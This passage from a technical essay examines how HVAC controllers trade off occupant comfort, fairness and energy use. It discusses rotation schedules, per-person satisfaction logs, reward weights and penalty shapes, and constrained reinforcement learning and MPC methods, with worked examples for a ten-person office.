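Each turn should last long enough for the room to reach the new temperature. If the setpoint changed every few minutes, the room would stay near 23.5 °C, which satisfies neither of the two people with the most extreme preferences. Whole days are long enough, and people can dress for them if the designer publishes the schedule. The designer should also set the floor over a fairly short period, such as a month. Over a whole year, a controller could reach 50% by holding 24.5 °C all summer and 22.5 °C all winter, which would save cooling energy but leave the same two people cold for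 six months.

### A log for each person

The percentage of satisfied people in a building doesn't show whether the same people are dissatisfied every day. The table compares a working week in two other offices of ten people, where two people are cold each day.

| | Same pair every day | Different pair each day |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied on any one day | 80% | 80% |
| Average for the week | 80% | 80% |
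| Lowest share for any person | 0% | 80% |
| Longest run of cold days for any person | 5 | 1 |

Real offices probably have at least some people in the first position, because individuals differ in lasting ways. In *The colours of comfort*, Gauthier et al. (2020) reviewed 5,576 survey responses from 258 people in six countries, each of whom voted repeatedly. They sorted the participants into four types by how warm or cold they tended to feel.

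To detect this, the designer needs a running total for each person. Here are three invented entries for one month, which use the preference question and identify each person by a code.

| Code | Prompts while present | Without change | Warmer | Cooler | No reply | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 32 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 80% to 90% |
| H | 20 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 75% to 85% |
| J | 40 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 | 5% to 55% |

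In the last column, the lower figure counts missing replies as dissatisfied and the higher figure counts them as satisfied. Person H works part-time, so the log counts only prompts sent while they were in the room. Person J asked for more warmth 18 times and ignored half of the prompts. A range as wide as J's is a reason to talk to that person.

Along with the overall percentage, the designer should report the lowest individual share and the longest run of days on which anyone was dissatisfied. These figures don't identify the person, although colleagues in a small office may guess. The controller can also delete individual votes after adding them to the totals, so that it stores less personal information than a full history would contain.

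### Controllers that use past treatment

Several researchers have tried to build this kind of fairness into the controller. In *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings*, Shin, Yus and colleagues (2017) describe their study as the first of fairness in buildings where occupants vote on the temperature. They took their definition of fairness from scheduling, the problem of sharing a limited resource over time. In simulations, they compared their method with the majority, mean, median and trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme preferences before averaging. In the ten-person office, dropping the highest and lowest preferences gives a trimmed mean of 22.88 °C, and one of the two dropped preferences belongs to a person who is already cold.

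*FaiR-IoT* (Elmalaki, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to find a weight for each person's requested temperature. The setpoint is the weighted average of the requests, and the reward includes a measure of fairness so that the controller does not keep favouring one person.

Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki (2023), in *FAIRO*, added a record of how the controller has treated each person. Every six minutes it works as follows:

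1. Compare the setpoint with the temperature each person wants. If they are within 2.5 °F (1.4 K), add a small amount to that person's satisfied total. Otherwise add it to their unsatisfied total.
2. Treat each person's two totals as the direction of an arrow, and measure how closely it lines up with the other people's arrows.
3. Find the person whose arrow differs most from the rest, because the controller has treated them unusually well or unusually badly.
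4. Let a neural network raise, lower or keep that person's weight.
5. Set the temperature to the weighted average of everyone's requests.

Half of the reward depends on how similar the arrows are, and the other half on comfort. Zhao and colleagues tested this on three simulated people in a house with one heating and cooling system. They wanted temperatures from 62 °F (16.7 °C) when asleep to 77 °F (25 °C) when relaxing. The table shows the share of recent steps on which each person was satisfied, once the controller had finished learning. Under rotation, the people take turns, and the setpoint at each step is exactly what one of them requested.

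| Rule | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

FAIRO satisfies the three people almost equally often, and each of them more often than the mean does. Rotation satisfies each of them more often still, and its lowest figure in the table is higher than FAIRO's highest, so someone who cares about the worst-off, as Rawls did, would choose rotation. Equality alone is a poor target, because a controller could achieve it by leaving everyone equally cold.

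However, the table probably makes rotation look better than it is, because it compares people's preferences with the setpoint, and no house can go from 16.7 to 25 °C in six minutes. PMV depends on conditions in the rooms, and by that measure the three rules perform nearly the same. The first person's average PMV was 0.35 under FAIRO and 0.37 under both the mean and rotation.

*FinA* (Zhao and Elmalaki, 2023) used a similar simulated house but replaced the learning with direct optimisation. In one of its five versions, each person has a past burden, which is the average distance between the temperature and their preference over the last ten hours, with recent hours counting more. The controller adds this to each person's present distance and picks the temperature that minimises the largest total. With no history, this minimises the largest present distance. In the ten-person office, if the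 occupant who prefers 26 °C had a past burden 1 K greater than everybody else's, the temperature would rise from 23.75 to 24.25 °C.

This version made the burdens almost equal. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.004, compared with about 0.16 for both the mean and rotation. But people with equal burdens can all be dissatisfied. At 24.25 °C, the occupants who prefer 21.5 and 26 °C are both outside their tolerance, so a controller that always chose this compromise would never satisfy either. Taking turns would satisfy each of them half the time. This is consistent with Zhao and Elmalaki's simulation, in which rotation had the highest overall satisfaction. However, rotation also fairly often left the temperature more than 10 °F (5.6 K) from what someone preferred.

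A controller that takes into account how it treated people in the past also gives them a new reason to exaggerate. Someone who always asks for 30 °C will appear dissatisfied whatever the controller does, and both methods respond by moving the temperature towards that person's request.

All four of these projects used simulated people. Only two teams, Erickson and Cerpa, and Kim and colleagues, tested their rules on real people, and neither tried a rule that considers how people were treated in the past. It is therefore unclear whether office workers would find a turn-taking schedule fair or would complain on days when it wasn't their turn.

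### What fairness costs

Alternating between 22.5 and 24.5 °C makes six people in the office worse off to make two better off. It also raises the average temperature by 1 K compared with holding 22.5 °C, which takes more heating in winter. *Diversity and Sustainability Trade-offs in Group Thermal Comfort Provision* (Ma, 2023) compared five strategies in simulation, including following the majority and a fairness rule that accounts for who was dissatisfied in the past. In these simulations, the majority rule matched individual votes best, while the fairness rule and a hybrid treated people most equally.

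Some studies have found improvements in fairness, comfort and energy use at the same time. *Rationale Management for Event-Based Arbitration of Thermal Quality in Shared Spaces* (von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff, 2022) simulated a system for resolving conflicts over temperature. The system produced higher satisfaction, greater fairness and lower energy demand than two traditional controls. Erickson and Cerpa's live voting used 10.1% less energy than the building's usual setpoints. The offices became 1.2 K warmer on average, but the laboratories became 1.8 K cooler.

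*OccuReward* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) reports a similar result for four simulated groups of occupants. A language model wrote the reward for a learned controller, first with energy goals alone and later with information about each group's satisfaction. The satisfaction score of the worst-off group, elderly women, rose from 0.12 to 0.80 out of 1, and energy costs fell by 3.2%. But costs varied by about as much between training runs, and the language model had also changed the weights on solar power and battery use at the same time. The four groups' preferred ranges also overlap between 23.6 and 23.8 °C, so one temperature could suit them all.

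Whether a fairer rule makes anyone worse off therefore depends on the current setpoint and people's comfort ranges. If the setpoint is wrong for most people, or if one temperature falls within everyone's range, a better rule can help the least comfortable people without hurting anybody. In the ten-person office, 22.5 °C already satisfies eight people, the most any temperature can, so changing it to satisfy the other two would make somebody else dissatisfied.

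### Personal heating, fans and seating

The conflict is much smaller if people don't all have to feel the same temperature. If heated chairs make a room at 23.0 °C feel 1.0 K warmer to one of the two cold occupants and 1.5 K warmer to the other, all ten are satisfied.

In summer the designer can do the reverse. At 24.5 °C the six people who are too warm need the room to feel 0.5 to 1.5 K cooler. Desk fans might achieve this, and the air conditioning then doesn't have to cool the room as much. *Optimal control-based coordinated operation strategy for fan and air conditioning systems* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that adjusts local fans to individual sensations and coordinates them with the air conditioning. It cut energy use by more than 20% in a simulation.

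Even with desk fans in a shared room, someone who turns the thermostat down instead of switching on a fan changes the temperature for everybody. In *Control behaviors and thermal comfort in a shared room with desk fans*, He, Li and colleagues (2018) studied how people use fans and thermostats together because this was unclear. Personal devices also differ in how much energy they use. Erickson and Cerpa found four portable heaters of 1,000 to 1,500 W in their building, and estimated that one such heater could add about 7% to the weekly energy use of the area around it. A heated chair needs far less power because it warms one person instead of the air.

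Seating can also help, because temperature usually varies within a room. In Kim and colleagues' laboratory, PMV varied by up to 1.26 points from place to place for the same clothing and activity. A designer could offer the warmest desks to the two cold occupants. If the office had a second zone with its own setpoint, they could have 25 °C there while the other eight had 22.5 °C, and everyone would be satisfied. Moving should be optional, since people may have good reasons to refuse, such as wanting to sit with their team.

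For this office, two heated chairs are worth trying before a turn-taking schedule that lowers average satisfaction by 20 percentage points. Within about a month, the designer could tell from the log whether the chairs had worked. If the two people were still cold, the designer would have to decide how many warm days to give them, and how much energy use and discomfort for others to accept for those days.

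## Writing comfort as a reward term

Many learned controllers for heating and cooling receive some version of the weighted reward described earlier, in which *w* sets how much discomfort counts against energy:

*r* = −energy − *w* × discomfort

The *Rewards* page in the documentation for Sinergym, a tool that connects learning algorithms to building simulations, describes ready-made rewards of this kind. They scale energy use and discomfort to similar sizes, weight each and add them, with separate comfort ranges for summer and winter. The terms are negative, so a perfect controller would score zero.

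Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, used Sinergym to simulate eight zones modelled on experimental houses in Morocco. Their reward at each ten-minute step is

*r* = −*ω* × *a* × *P* − (1 − *ω*) × *b* × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₈)

*P* is the power that heating and cooling use, and *c*ᵢ is how many degrees zone *i* is outside the comfort band of 20 to 26 °C. The constants *a* and *b* scale watts and degrees to similar sizes, and *ω* (omega), between 0 and 1, sets energy's share of the reward. Dividing everything by *ω* × *a* gives the simpler form above, with *w* equal to (1 − *ω*)*b* / (*ωa*). Raising *ω* from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore cuts *w* to a third of its value.

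### Four penalty shapes

Suppose a room's comfort band starts at 21 °C and each extra degree of heating takes 1 unit of energy per hour. The controller heats as long as a little more warmth reduces the penalty by more than the extra energy used. The table compares four penalties on a mild day, when the room would be 19 °C without heating, and on a cold day, when it would be 15 °C. For the PPD row, PMV is assumed to be zero at 22 °C and to change by 0.3 points per degree.

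| Penalty per hour | Mild day | Cold day | Penalty avoided by heating from 12 to 13 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 2 for each degree below the band | 21.0 °C | 21.0 °C | 2 |
| Squared: the square of the degrees below the band | 20.5 °C | 20.5 °C | 17 |
| PPD: 0.2 for each percentage point | 20.7 °C | 20.7 °C | 0.5 |
| Fixed fine: 4 whenever the room is below the band | 21.0 °C | 15.0 °C, no heating | 0 |

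The linear penalty makes the controller heat either all the way to the band or not at all. Each degree below the band reduces the reward by 2 units, and heating the room by one degree reduces it by 1, so the controller heats to exactly 21.0 °C. If the penalty weight were below 1, it wouldn't heat at all. Heating above 21.0 °C doesn't increase the reward in steady conditions, so the controller leaves no margin, and an open door quickly cools the room below the band.

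With the squared penalty, being slightly too cold adds almost no penalty, so the controller always stops a little short of the band. The gap is 1/(2*w*), which is 0.5 K at a weight *w* of 1 and 0.1 K at a weight of 5, so the temperature changes gradually with the weight. The penalty also grows faster than the violation, so one room 2 K too cold adds twice the penalty of two rooms that are each 1 K too cold.

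PPD behaves like the squared penalty near neutral, but it can't exceed 100%. It rises fastest when PMV is about 1.5 points from neutral, and as PMV falls from −2.5 to −3, PPD rises only from 93% to 99%. If a weak heating system could only raise a room from 12 to 13 °C, the controller would leave the heating off to save energy, because PPD would barely fall.

A fixed penalty has the worst effect on the coldest days. On the cold day in the table, avoiding the penalty of 4 would take 6 units of heating, so the controller switches the heating off. Heating partway to 20 °C would take 5 units and leave the penalty unchanged.

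Some published rewards come close to a fixed fine. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, use a daytime band of 21 to 24 °C. If *g* is the distance from the middle of the band, their comfort reward is

- 2 − 2/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)) inside the band
- 1 − 2/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)) outside it

This gives +0.36 just inside the edge and −0.64 just outside it. The reward never falls below −1, however cold the room becomes, so crossing the edge lowers the reward more than any further cooling can. The energy term partly makes up for this. When the room is too cold in winter, the energy penalty shrinks as the controller uses more energy, which rewards continued heating.

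*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* also makes energy count for less when people are uncomfortable:

*r* = −*ω* × *a* × *P* / √(1 + *C*) − (1 − *ω*) × *b* × *C*

where *C* is the average number of degrees by which the rooms are outside their comfort bands. When *C* is 3, energy counts half as much as usual. This discount can backfire. Suppose that *ω* is 0.75 and the scaling makes full power count the same as one degree. Running at full power then scores −0.75 if every room is comfortable and −0.74 if *C* is 0.5, so a little discomfort slightly improves the score.

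### Comparing studies that use different rewards

According to Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) in *PIRS*, Eisuke Togashi noted in a 2025 review in the journal *Energy and Buildings* that most reward formulas for heating and cooling are specific to one problem and rarely transfer to other climates or types of building.

Weights can mean different things even in formulas that use the same symbols. Ziadi and colleagues sum discomfort across eight zones, while the underfloor heating study averages it across rooms. If only one of eight zones is too cold, by one degree, the sum is 1 and the average is 0.125. With the same *ω* and scaling constants, discomfort would count eight times as much in the first study as in the second.

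Total rewards aren't comparable either. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues compared their controller with two earlier ones, both of which minimised operating cost plus ten times discomfort. One of them multiplied the whole reward by 0.05, which leaves the trade-off between cost and discomfort unchanged but makes the score for the same behaviour one-twentieth the size.

Some comparisons between rewards change more than the comfort term. Zaregarizi and Yavari tested rewards in five simulated buildings, and their preferred one used 1 − |PMV|/3 as the comfort score. With it, swings in electricity demand were 1.78 times as large as under a rule-based controller, compared with 2.47 times for a reward that used the distance from 21 °C. They attribute the improvement to PMV, but their preferred reward also gave twice as much weight to a term for the cost or carbon intensity of grid electricity, which could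 explain the difference.

A more serious problem with the comfort score is that Zaregarizi and Yavari calculated PMV from the outdoor temperature, because the simulation didn't provide indoor air temperatures. The controller can't change the outdoor temperature, so it couldn't learn from this score to keep anyone comfortable.

Controllers trained with the same reward can perform differently. Ziadi and colleagues trained one controller with the PPO algorithm and another with SAC, using the same reward formula. Over a simulated year, the PPO controller used 8,126 kWh and had at least one zone outside the comfort band 15.4% of the time. The SAC controller used 6,034 kWh but had at least one zone outside the band 37.8% of the time. To be compared fairly, studies therefore need to use the same test building and report energy in kilowatt-hours and discomfort in kelvin-hours for each room.

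### Choosing a weight for the ten-person office

In winter, suppose that the ten-person office would be colder than 21.5 °C without heating and that each extra degree costs 1 unit of energy. Discomfort is the sum of everyone's distance from their preferred temperature, so the controller chooses the temperature *T* that minimises

*T* + *w* × (|*T* − *t*₁| + |*T* − *t*₂| + … + |*T* − *t*₁₀|)

Each degree of warming brings the room closer to what some people prefer and further from what others prefer, so it reduces total discomfort by the number of people who prefer a warmer room minus the number who don't. Heating is worthwhile when *w* times that difference is more than 1.

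| Room temperature (°C) | Prefer it warmer | Do not | Discomfort removed per degree | Weight needed to heat further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 21.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Above 0.1 |
| 21.5 to 22.0 | 9 | 1 | 8 | Above 0.125 |
| 22.0 to 22.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Above 0.25 |
| 22.5 to 23.0 | 4 | 6 | −2 | No weight is enough |

The controller doesn't heat when the weight is below 0.1. It holds 21.5 °C at weights from 0.1 to 0.125, 22.0 °C from 0.125 to 0.25, and 22.5 °C above 0.25.

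Above 22.5 °C, every extra degree uses energy and also adds 2 to total discomfort. A larger weight makes that added discomfort count for more. A designer who keeps raising a uniform weight in response to complaints from the two people at the warm end can therefore warm the room to 22.5 °C but no further. That temperature is still 1.5 and 2.0 K below the lowest temperatures the two people accept.

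Squaring the distances helps only slightly. The best temperature is then 23.05 − 1/(20*w*), which approaches the mean preference of 23.05 °C as the weight *w* grows.

The designer could instead give the two cold people a larger weight than the others, but with a linear penalty the temperature changes abruptly as that weight increases. If *w* is large enough that energy hardly matters, counting each of them as three people raises the temperature to 23.0 °C, which satisfies neither. Counting each as five raises it to 25.5 °C, which satisfies both but makes the other eight too warm.

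### How weighted rewards fail, and what the logs show

A weighted reward lets the controller allow discomfort whenever that saves the most on energy. Suppose the office has a weight of 0.15, so it normally stays at 22.0 °C, and electricity costs twice as much between 7 and 9 in the morning. The thresholds double during those hours, so heating is no longer worth its cost. The controller can store some heat in the building beforehand, but anyone who arrives early will probably find the room cooling down. The day's total discomfort may still look small. Plotting violations by hour alongside the electricity price can reveal the problem.

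Averaging across rooms can hide one cold room. In a simulated winter in the underfloor heating study, most violations occurred in one bedroom, which fell up to 2 °C below its comfort limit in the coldest months. The house has seven heating zones, so a 2 °C violation there adds only 0.29 °C to the average in the reward. The researchers raised *ω* from 0.5 in their pilot study to 0.75 for this house, after preliminary tests suggested that this saved energy without harming comfort. Their trial in the real house ran from 24 March to 5 April, in mild and sunny weather, so it doesn't show whether the bedroom gets cold in winter.

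Summing discomfort across rooms instead of averaging it doesn't solve this, because the controller can still offset one bad room against several good ones. In Ziadi and colleagues' simulation, the SAC controller left one zone with 10,713 K h of violations over the year, equivalent to a constant 1.2 K outside the band. That zone was also the most crowded, with eight of the 35 occupants in 16 m². They attribute the violations to the crowding, which made the temperature rise quickly, and to the controller's failure to anticipate the rise. Their reward weights every zone equally, so this one had an eighth of the weight in the discomfort term although it held nearly a quarter of the people. Weighting zones by number of occupants would correct this. The logs should also list each room's violations separately, with the worst room next to the average.

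The reward can also fail to account for people because the controller assumes that the building is empty. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues widen the comfort band to 15–30 °C from 8 pm to 7 am. On winter nights, their comfort reward falls with distance from the bottom of this band, from +1 at 15 °C to almost zero at 22 °C. As the room cooled toward 15 °C, someone working at 9 pm would get colder while the comfort reward rose. The violation log would contain no record of the problem, because it uses the same band. The designer could look for such cases by comparing room temperatures with door-entry records, or by asking people who work late. Occupancy sensors can cause the same failure if they miss someone sitting still.

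A weight can also stop working when the tariff or the season changes. If the price of electricity doubles permanently, the office with a weight of 0.15 goes from 22.0 °C to no heating. A controller that doesn't receive the price as an input makes this change only after the designer retrains it with the new price.

In summer, cooling uses energy, so saving energy now favours a warmer room. Suppose that preferences stay the same and each degree of cooling uses 1 unit of energy. Between 25.5 and 23 °C, eight people want the room cooler and two don't, so each degree of cooling reduces total discomfort by 6. At a weight of 0.15, that reduction is worth 0.9 units, slightly less than the energy used, so the controller holds 25.5 °C. This satisfies only the two people who were cold all winter. At a weight of 0.17, the controller would cool the room to 23 °C and satisfy the other eight.

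This failure appears in the logs as a sudden change in room temperature and in votes for "warmer" or "cooler" soon after a new tariff or season begins. A designer can check for it in advance by simulating the controller with each season's weather and several electricity prices.

### Weights that change with the weather

Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues adjust the weight automatically. Their reward is

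*r* = *α* × comfort reward + (1 − *α*) × energy reward

and in winter the comfort weight is

*α* = 1/(1 + *e*^(17.5 − *h*))

where *h* is the difference between the outdoor temperature and a reference indoor temperature, which is 22.5 °C during the day. When it is 10 °C outside, *α* is about 0.007. It rises to 0.5 at 5 °C and 0.993 at 0 °C, so comfort takes over almost completely within a 10-degree drop. Comfort still matters on mild days, because the energy reward is positive only when the room is inside the comfort band.

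They compared this scheme with a fixed weight of 0.5 in two simulated buildings, each for two weeks. In a heated Belgian house with the same floor area and family of five as the Brussels house described earlier, the changing weight kept discomfort close to zero, while the fixed weight allowed much more discomfort. In a small office near Denver that needed cooling, the changing weight allowed 0.60 K h of discomfort, and the fixed weight also performed well. The changing weight used less energy in both buildings.

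In these results the scheme did better than one fixed weight, but it might not do better than a fixed weight tuned for each building. The scheme also has its own constant, the 17.5 in the formula, which the researchers chose empirically, much as other designers choose a weight. When they replaced it with 0 in the heated house, comfort was similar but energy use rose. With 35, the controller saved energy by keeping the house close to the lower comfort limit, and discomfort increased.

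The summer formula has a flaw that these tests could not reveal. It reverses the sign of the exponent, giving

*α* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*h* − 17.5))

At 30 °C outside, *α* is almost 1. As the weather gets hotter, *h* keeps growing, so *α* falls to 0.5 at 40 °C and about 0.12 at 42 °C. Comfort would therefore lose most of its weight during an extreme heatwave. The Denver test didn't reach these temperatures, as it only went a little above 25 °C outdoors.

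### The case for rewards

A reward can guide the controller even when a constraint would be impossible to meet. If the Brussels house starts the day at 18 °C with a lower limit of 21 °C, a linear or squared penalty still makes 19 °C better than 18 °C. In the ten-person office, where people's needs conflict, minimizing the sum of distances still gives a definite temperature.

Rewards can also make learning easier. A controller that learns by trial and error has to recognise which of two poor attempts was slightly better. Ziadi and colleagues chose a linear penalty partly for this reason, as it grows in proportion to the violation. A fixed penalty lacks this advantage because it is the same whether a room is slightly too cold or freezing.

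Finally, a weight makes the trade-off explicit. In the office, a weight of 0.3 means that the controller will use up to 0.3 units of energy to bring one person one degree closer to their preferred temperature. If the designer publishes the weight in energy per kelvin-hour for each person, the occupants can understand the trade-off and object to it. They can learn very little from an *ω* of 0.75 without the scaling constants.

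## Writing comfort as a constraint

A designer who doesn't want the controller to sacrifice comfort, however much energy that would save, can write comfort as a constraint instead. Engineers often call such a constraint "hard", but they use the word for requirements that allow very different things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven forms of constraint.

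### Four requirements that are all called hard

Take an office that is open 10 hours a day and 20 days a month. The designer could require any of the following:

- **Every moment:** the room is never outside the comfort band.
- **Set probability:** at least 95% of days pass without any violation.
- **Budget:** violations total no more than 10 K h in any month.
- **Average:** violations come to no more than 10 K h a month when averaged over all the months the controller might face.

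The table applies these to three invented records, each ten months long.

| What happened | Every moment | Set probability | Budget | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 K too cold all the time | Broken | Broken | Met | Met |
| 1 K too cold for one whole day each month | Broken | Met | Met | Met |
| Comfortable for nine months, then 1 K too cold for ten days | Broken | Met | Broken | Met |

The first record violates two of the requirements, though nobody would notice the conditions it describes. The third record satisfies the requirement on the average even though people were cold for half of the last month.

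An average can also hide large differences between runs of the same controller. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a small example in which a controller earns one unit of reward for each unit of damage it causes. The best policy under a limit on average damage chooses the damaging action at random, with a probability that makes the average equal the limit. If the limit is 5, about one run in six has no damage, and about one in seven has more than 10.

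Probabilities need similar care, because keeping a room comfortable 95% of the time is different from keeping it comfortable on 95% of days. In an office day of 40 quarter-hours, a requirement of 95% of the time allows two cold quarter-hours every morning, so every day could contain a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a probability requirement with one on the average share of time spent in a safe region, which ordinary learning algorithms can handle. It notes that meeting the average is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

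A designer can make the replacement safe by setting a stricter limit. The probability of any violation in a day is at most the expected number of violated steps, so an average of at most 0.05 cold quarter-hours a day guarantees that at least 95% of days have none. But this limit also rules out some controllers that meet the original requirement. A controller that leaves the room cold all day on one day in twenty averages two cold quarter-hours a day, 40 times the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a well-chosen cumulative limit can imply a probability requirement, although the two are not equivalent.

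### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most constrained reinforcement learning uses the average form. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats controllers that minimise one cost while keeping others within set limits. An ordinary Markov decision process is the formal model of the loop of states, actions and rewards described earlier. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a limit, *d*. For heating, the reward is minus the energy used, and the cost *v* is the number of kelvins by which the room is outside its band. The problem is to find the policy *π* that will

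maximise *R*(*π*) subject to *V*(*π*) ≤ *d*

where *R*(*π*) is the expected discounted sum of the rewards and *V*(*π*) is the expected discounted sum of the costs.

Discounting makes the limit *d* hard to interpret as a quantity of discomfort. If the discount factor is 0.99, a room that is always 1 K too cold has a *V* of 100, regardless of how many hours the designer wants the limit to cover. A violation early in the run also counts for more than the same violation later.

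Setting *d* to zero requires practically every run to have no violations, because violations are never negative and so cannot cancel out in the expected sum. Liebeskind and colleagues chose zero to require comfort at every step.

### Lagrangian training step by step

The usual way to solve this problem is to put a price on violations and adjust the price during training. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, *λ*. Training repeats these steps:

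1. **Collect experience.** Run the current policy in the simulator, and record the energy used and the violation at each step.
2. **Update the policy.** Hold *λ* fixed and adjust the policy to increase the sum of −energy − *λv*. This is the weighted reward from the previous section, with *λ* as the weight.
3. **Estimate the violation.** Liebeskind and colleagues train a second neural network to predict *V* for the current policy. A simpler method is to take the average violation in the latest batch of experience.
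4. **Update the multiplier.** Add *η* × (estimated *V* − *d*) to *λ*, where *η* sets how fast the price moves.
5. **Apply the cap.** If *λ* is now negative, set it to zero. If it is above a chosen maximum, set it to that maximum.

For example, suppose *λ* is 2, *η* is 0.1 and *d* is 5. If the estimated violation is 8, *λ* rises to 2.3, and the next policy update gives comfort more weight. If the estimate then falls to 3, *λ* drops to 2.1. Ideally, *λ* ends up just high enough for the policy to meet the limit.

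The designer no longer picks a weight but still has to pick the limit, the speed and the cap. The multiplier also may not settle. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained policies on simulated commercial buildings from a 2026 competition. In their two longest Lagrangian runs, the multiplier rose from 1 to 61 and 50, and was still rising when training ended. The violation had fallen below the limit only in rounds that simulated an almost empty building.

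### Exact penalties in model predictive control

MPC can include the comfort band directly in the plan it computes. If no plan keeps the room inside the band, however, the problem has no solution and the controller has nothing to carry out. Engineers therefore add a slack variable, *s*, which measures how far the planned temperature may go outside the band, and penalise it:

minimise energy + *ρ* × *s*, with the temperature at least the lower limit − *s*

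This resembles the weighted form, but with a linear penalty and a large enough *ρ*, the best plan is exactly the one the strict constraint would give, as long as such a plan exists. Engineers call this an exact penalty. Liebeskind and colleagues take the result from *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000).

The threshold for *ρ* is the constraint's shadow price, the extra energy needed to reduce the violation by one more unit. In the previous section's example, the shadow price is 1 unit per degree, so any linear penalty above 1 holds the room at exactly 21.0 °C. A squared penalty leaves some violation at any weight.

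A designer rarely knows the shadow price in advance, and it changes with the weather and the building. Chen and colleagues found a weight that matched the strict constraint almost perfectly on their training buildings but was too low for some of the 48 buildings they tested next. The safe choice is a weight far above any plausible threshold. Liebeskind and colleagues used a weight of 1,000, and energy use differed by only 0.7% from the result with a weight of 100.

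Even an exact penalty applies only to the predicted temperature. If the model or the forecast is wrong, the actual room temperature can still leave the comfort band.

### Filters that check each action

A filter uses a model to check each controller action before the action reaches the equipment. Some filters, called shields, block unacceptable actions, while others, called projections, replace each one with the nearest acceptable action.

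Chen and colleagues tested a filter that projects the policy's actions onto a set of acceptable ones. Every five minutes, the policy proposes an airflow and an amount of heat for each zone, and a simple thermal model predicts the zone's next temperature. The comfort limits and the equipment's capacity define a polygon of acceptable combinations. If the proposal is outside the polygon, the filter moves it to the closest point inside. If no combination is acceptable, the filter passes the policy's action through unchanged, so it gives no protection when the constraint cannot be met.

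The filter reduced comfort loss from the start of training, and at the first evaluation policies without it had about 150 times as much. After about 1.3 million steps, though, the filtered policy began to use energy less efficiently. Chen and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that the learning algorithm may attribute results to the action the policy proposed rather than the corrected action the building received.

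A filter like this suits requirements that depend on the next few minutes, but not a requirement that someone be satisfied for half of the month, which can't be judged from a single action.

Another approach is to check a policy after training. Ziadi and colleagues calculated how far temperatures could differ from those in recorded simulations, given how strongly the building and the policy respond to changes. The result was about 1.0 °C, and half the width of their comfort band is 3 °C, so they certified the policy as safe with a margin of 2.003 °C. If the assumptions held, rooms that started inside the band would never leave it. Yet the certified policy is the PPO controller from the previous section, which had at least one zone outside the band 15.4% of the time. One weak point is that they estimated the building's responses from recorded data, which may not include the strongest possible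 one. A designer should compare any such certificate with the violation log.

### When the constraint is impossible to meet

Suppose a room starts the day at 18 °C, the comfort band begins at 21 °C, and the heating can raise the temperature by at most 1 K an hour. Even at full power, the room spends three hours below the band, an average of 1.5 K below it, so every policy has at least 4.5 K h of violation.

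Lagrangian training with a limit of zero fails here because the estimated violation is always above the limit, so every update raises the multiplier *λ*. If *η* is 0.1 and we ignore discounting, each round adds at least 0.45 to *λ*, which rises from zero to a cap of 100 within 223 rounds and stays there.

In the Brussels house, a simulated run can begin with the room outside its comfort band. The multiplier reached its cap of 100 in all ten of Liebeskind and colleagues' Lagrangian runs, so the cap became the weight on comfort violations. Liebeskind and colleagues had picked that number by hand, and a cap of 50 or 500 might have produced a different controller.

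There are three common remedies.

**Slack.** The designer can accept that the constraint is really a large penalty, choose the weight or cap deliberately, and publish it.

With a positive budget, such as 6 K h in the example above, the multiplier can fall again whenever the violation is below the budget, so the multiplier can settle. But this is a different requirement, and it permits 6 K h of discomfort even on days when the controller could have avoided it all.

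A controller can rank comfort above cost. It first makes the violation of the comfort constraint as small as possible, then picks the cheapest action that achieves this. Chen and colleagues' MPC does this when no action satisfies the constraint.

A ranking gives a definite answer even in the ten-person office, where no temperature satisfies everyone. If the violation is the total number of degrees by which the room is outside people's individual ranges, it is smallest at 23.5 °C. At that temperature, the two people at the warm end are 0.5 and 1.0 K too cold and the person at the cool end is 0.5 K too warm, a total of 2.0 K. If each degree of heating costs 1 unit, a linear penalty with any weight above 1 gives the same temperature in winter. However, only seven people are satisfied at 23.5 °C, one fewer than at 22.5 °C, so the designer has to decide whether to measure the violation in degrees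 or in people before using a ranking.

### Kelvin-hour budgets in an occupied home

A budget is easier to discuss with occupants than a weight, but most controllers can't take one as an input. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, built one that can. The user sets a budget for the average violation in each 15-minute step. A budget of 0.02 K h per step, for example, allows the room to be 0.08 K outside its band on average. The controller then repeats these steps:

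1. Measure the violation over the last 15 minutes.
2. Subtract it from the budget for one step, and add the result to a running balance.
3. If the balance is positive, relax the temperature limits used for planning, up to a set maximum. If it is negative, tighten them by a safety margin that allows for prediction errors.
4. Make a plan with the new limits, carry out its first step, and start again.

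With Shi and Jones's settings and a budget of 0.02, each step without a violation relaxes the limits by 0.02 K. Each step at 1 K below the band uses 0.25 K h and tightens the limits by 0.23 K. The limits always stay between their maximum and minimum.

They tested the controller in an occupied house in Switzerland with a heat pump and underfloor heating, in three six-day runs between March and May 2026. The lower limit was 21.5 °C, and they reduced it in sunny weather because of the residents' feedback. The table converts the results to kelvin-hours per day.

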